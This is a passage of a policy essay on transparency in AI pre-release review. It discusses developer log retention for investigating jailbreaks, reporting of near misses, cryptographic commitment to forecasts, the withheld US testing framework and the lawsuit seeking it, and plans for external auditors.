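Developers of hosted models have better evidence of misuse than the incident databases discussed earlier, because they can search their own logs. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and says that this hurts its relationship with customers. If a victim discovers an attack two months later, the relevant conversations may already be gone. Keeping everything for years would help investigators, but thieves could target the stored private conversations.

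Reports should cover near misses as well as harm. If a filter stops an attack at the last step, the public record shows no harm, but reviewers learn that somebody wanted to carry out the attack and knew how to start. Near misses are also more common than disasters, so reviewers can learn from them sooner.

When reviewers publish their reasons, other people can check the decision against what the reviewers knew at the time. Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 dispute names the older models the company compared with Fable, so anyone with access to the Amazon report and those models could repeat the comparison. OpenAI's statement about GPT-6.1 gives two reasons but no threshold or score, which leaves much less to check.

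A developer that can't safely publish its reasons and forecasts when it makes a decision can still prove later that it didn't change them. It can publish a cryptographic hash of the document that records them, which is a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered a word. A year later, when the details are no longer sensitive, it can publish the document, and anyone can recompute the code to check that it matches. This works only if the developer commits to a publication date in advance, since it could otherwise reveal only the forecasts that turned out well.

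### The unpublished US framework

The US government's framework for testing models before release gives outsiders almost none of this. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration finished it by its August 1 deadline but wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say whether one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company submitted Astra and called the process "productive".

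Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged internal discussions. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government had reached an agreement with the non-profit in September.

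There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them, and a list of what the tests found could help an attacker. A column in Semafor adds that the government may want to keep secret what it learns about a model's usefulness for cyberattack and defence. But it also points out that regulators don't use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars, and says the government probably doesn't have much of a method yet.

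None of these reasons justifies keeping everything secret. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reported that a White House spokesperson defended withholding even unclassified material, saying officials won't "broadcast" it to everyone. The government could keep its test questions secret but publish which kinds of harm it considers, roughly where it sets the risk threshold, which models it has reviewed and what it decided. Without this information, if a reviewed model later causes harm, outsiders won't know whether the tests missed the danger, the government found it and accepted it, or nobody checked for it.

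The government's testing centre has become less open as well. CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tested Fable 5's safeguards, has been renamed CAISSI and has no permanent leader. It has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Anthropic says the centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5 were extraordinarily strong. A published report from the centre would be better evidence, because Anthropic has an interest in the answer.

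Some outside checking may come through the voluntary White House accord instead. On December 3, its six signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor with access to a company's files could see the part of the 100-model table that outsiders can't, including models the company shelved without telling anyone. The auditor could publish how many models the company flagged and how accurate its forecasts were without revealing dangerous details.
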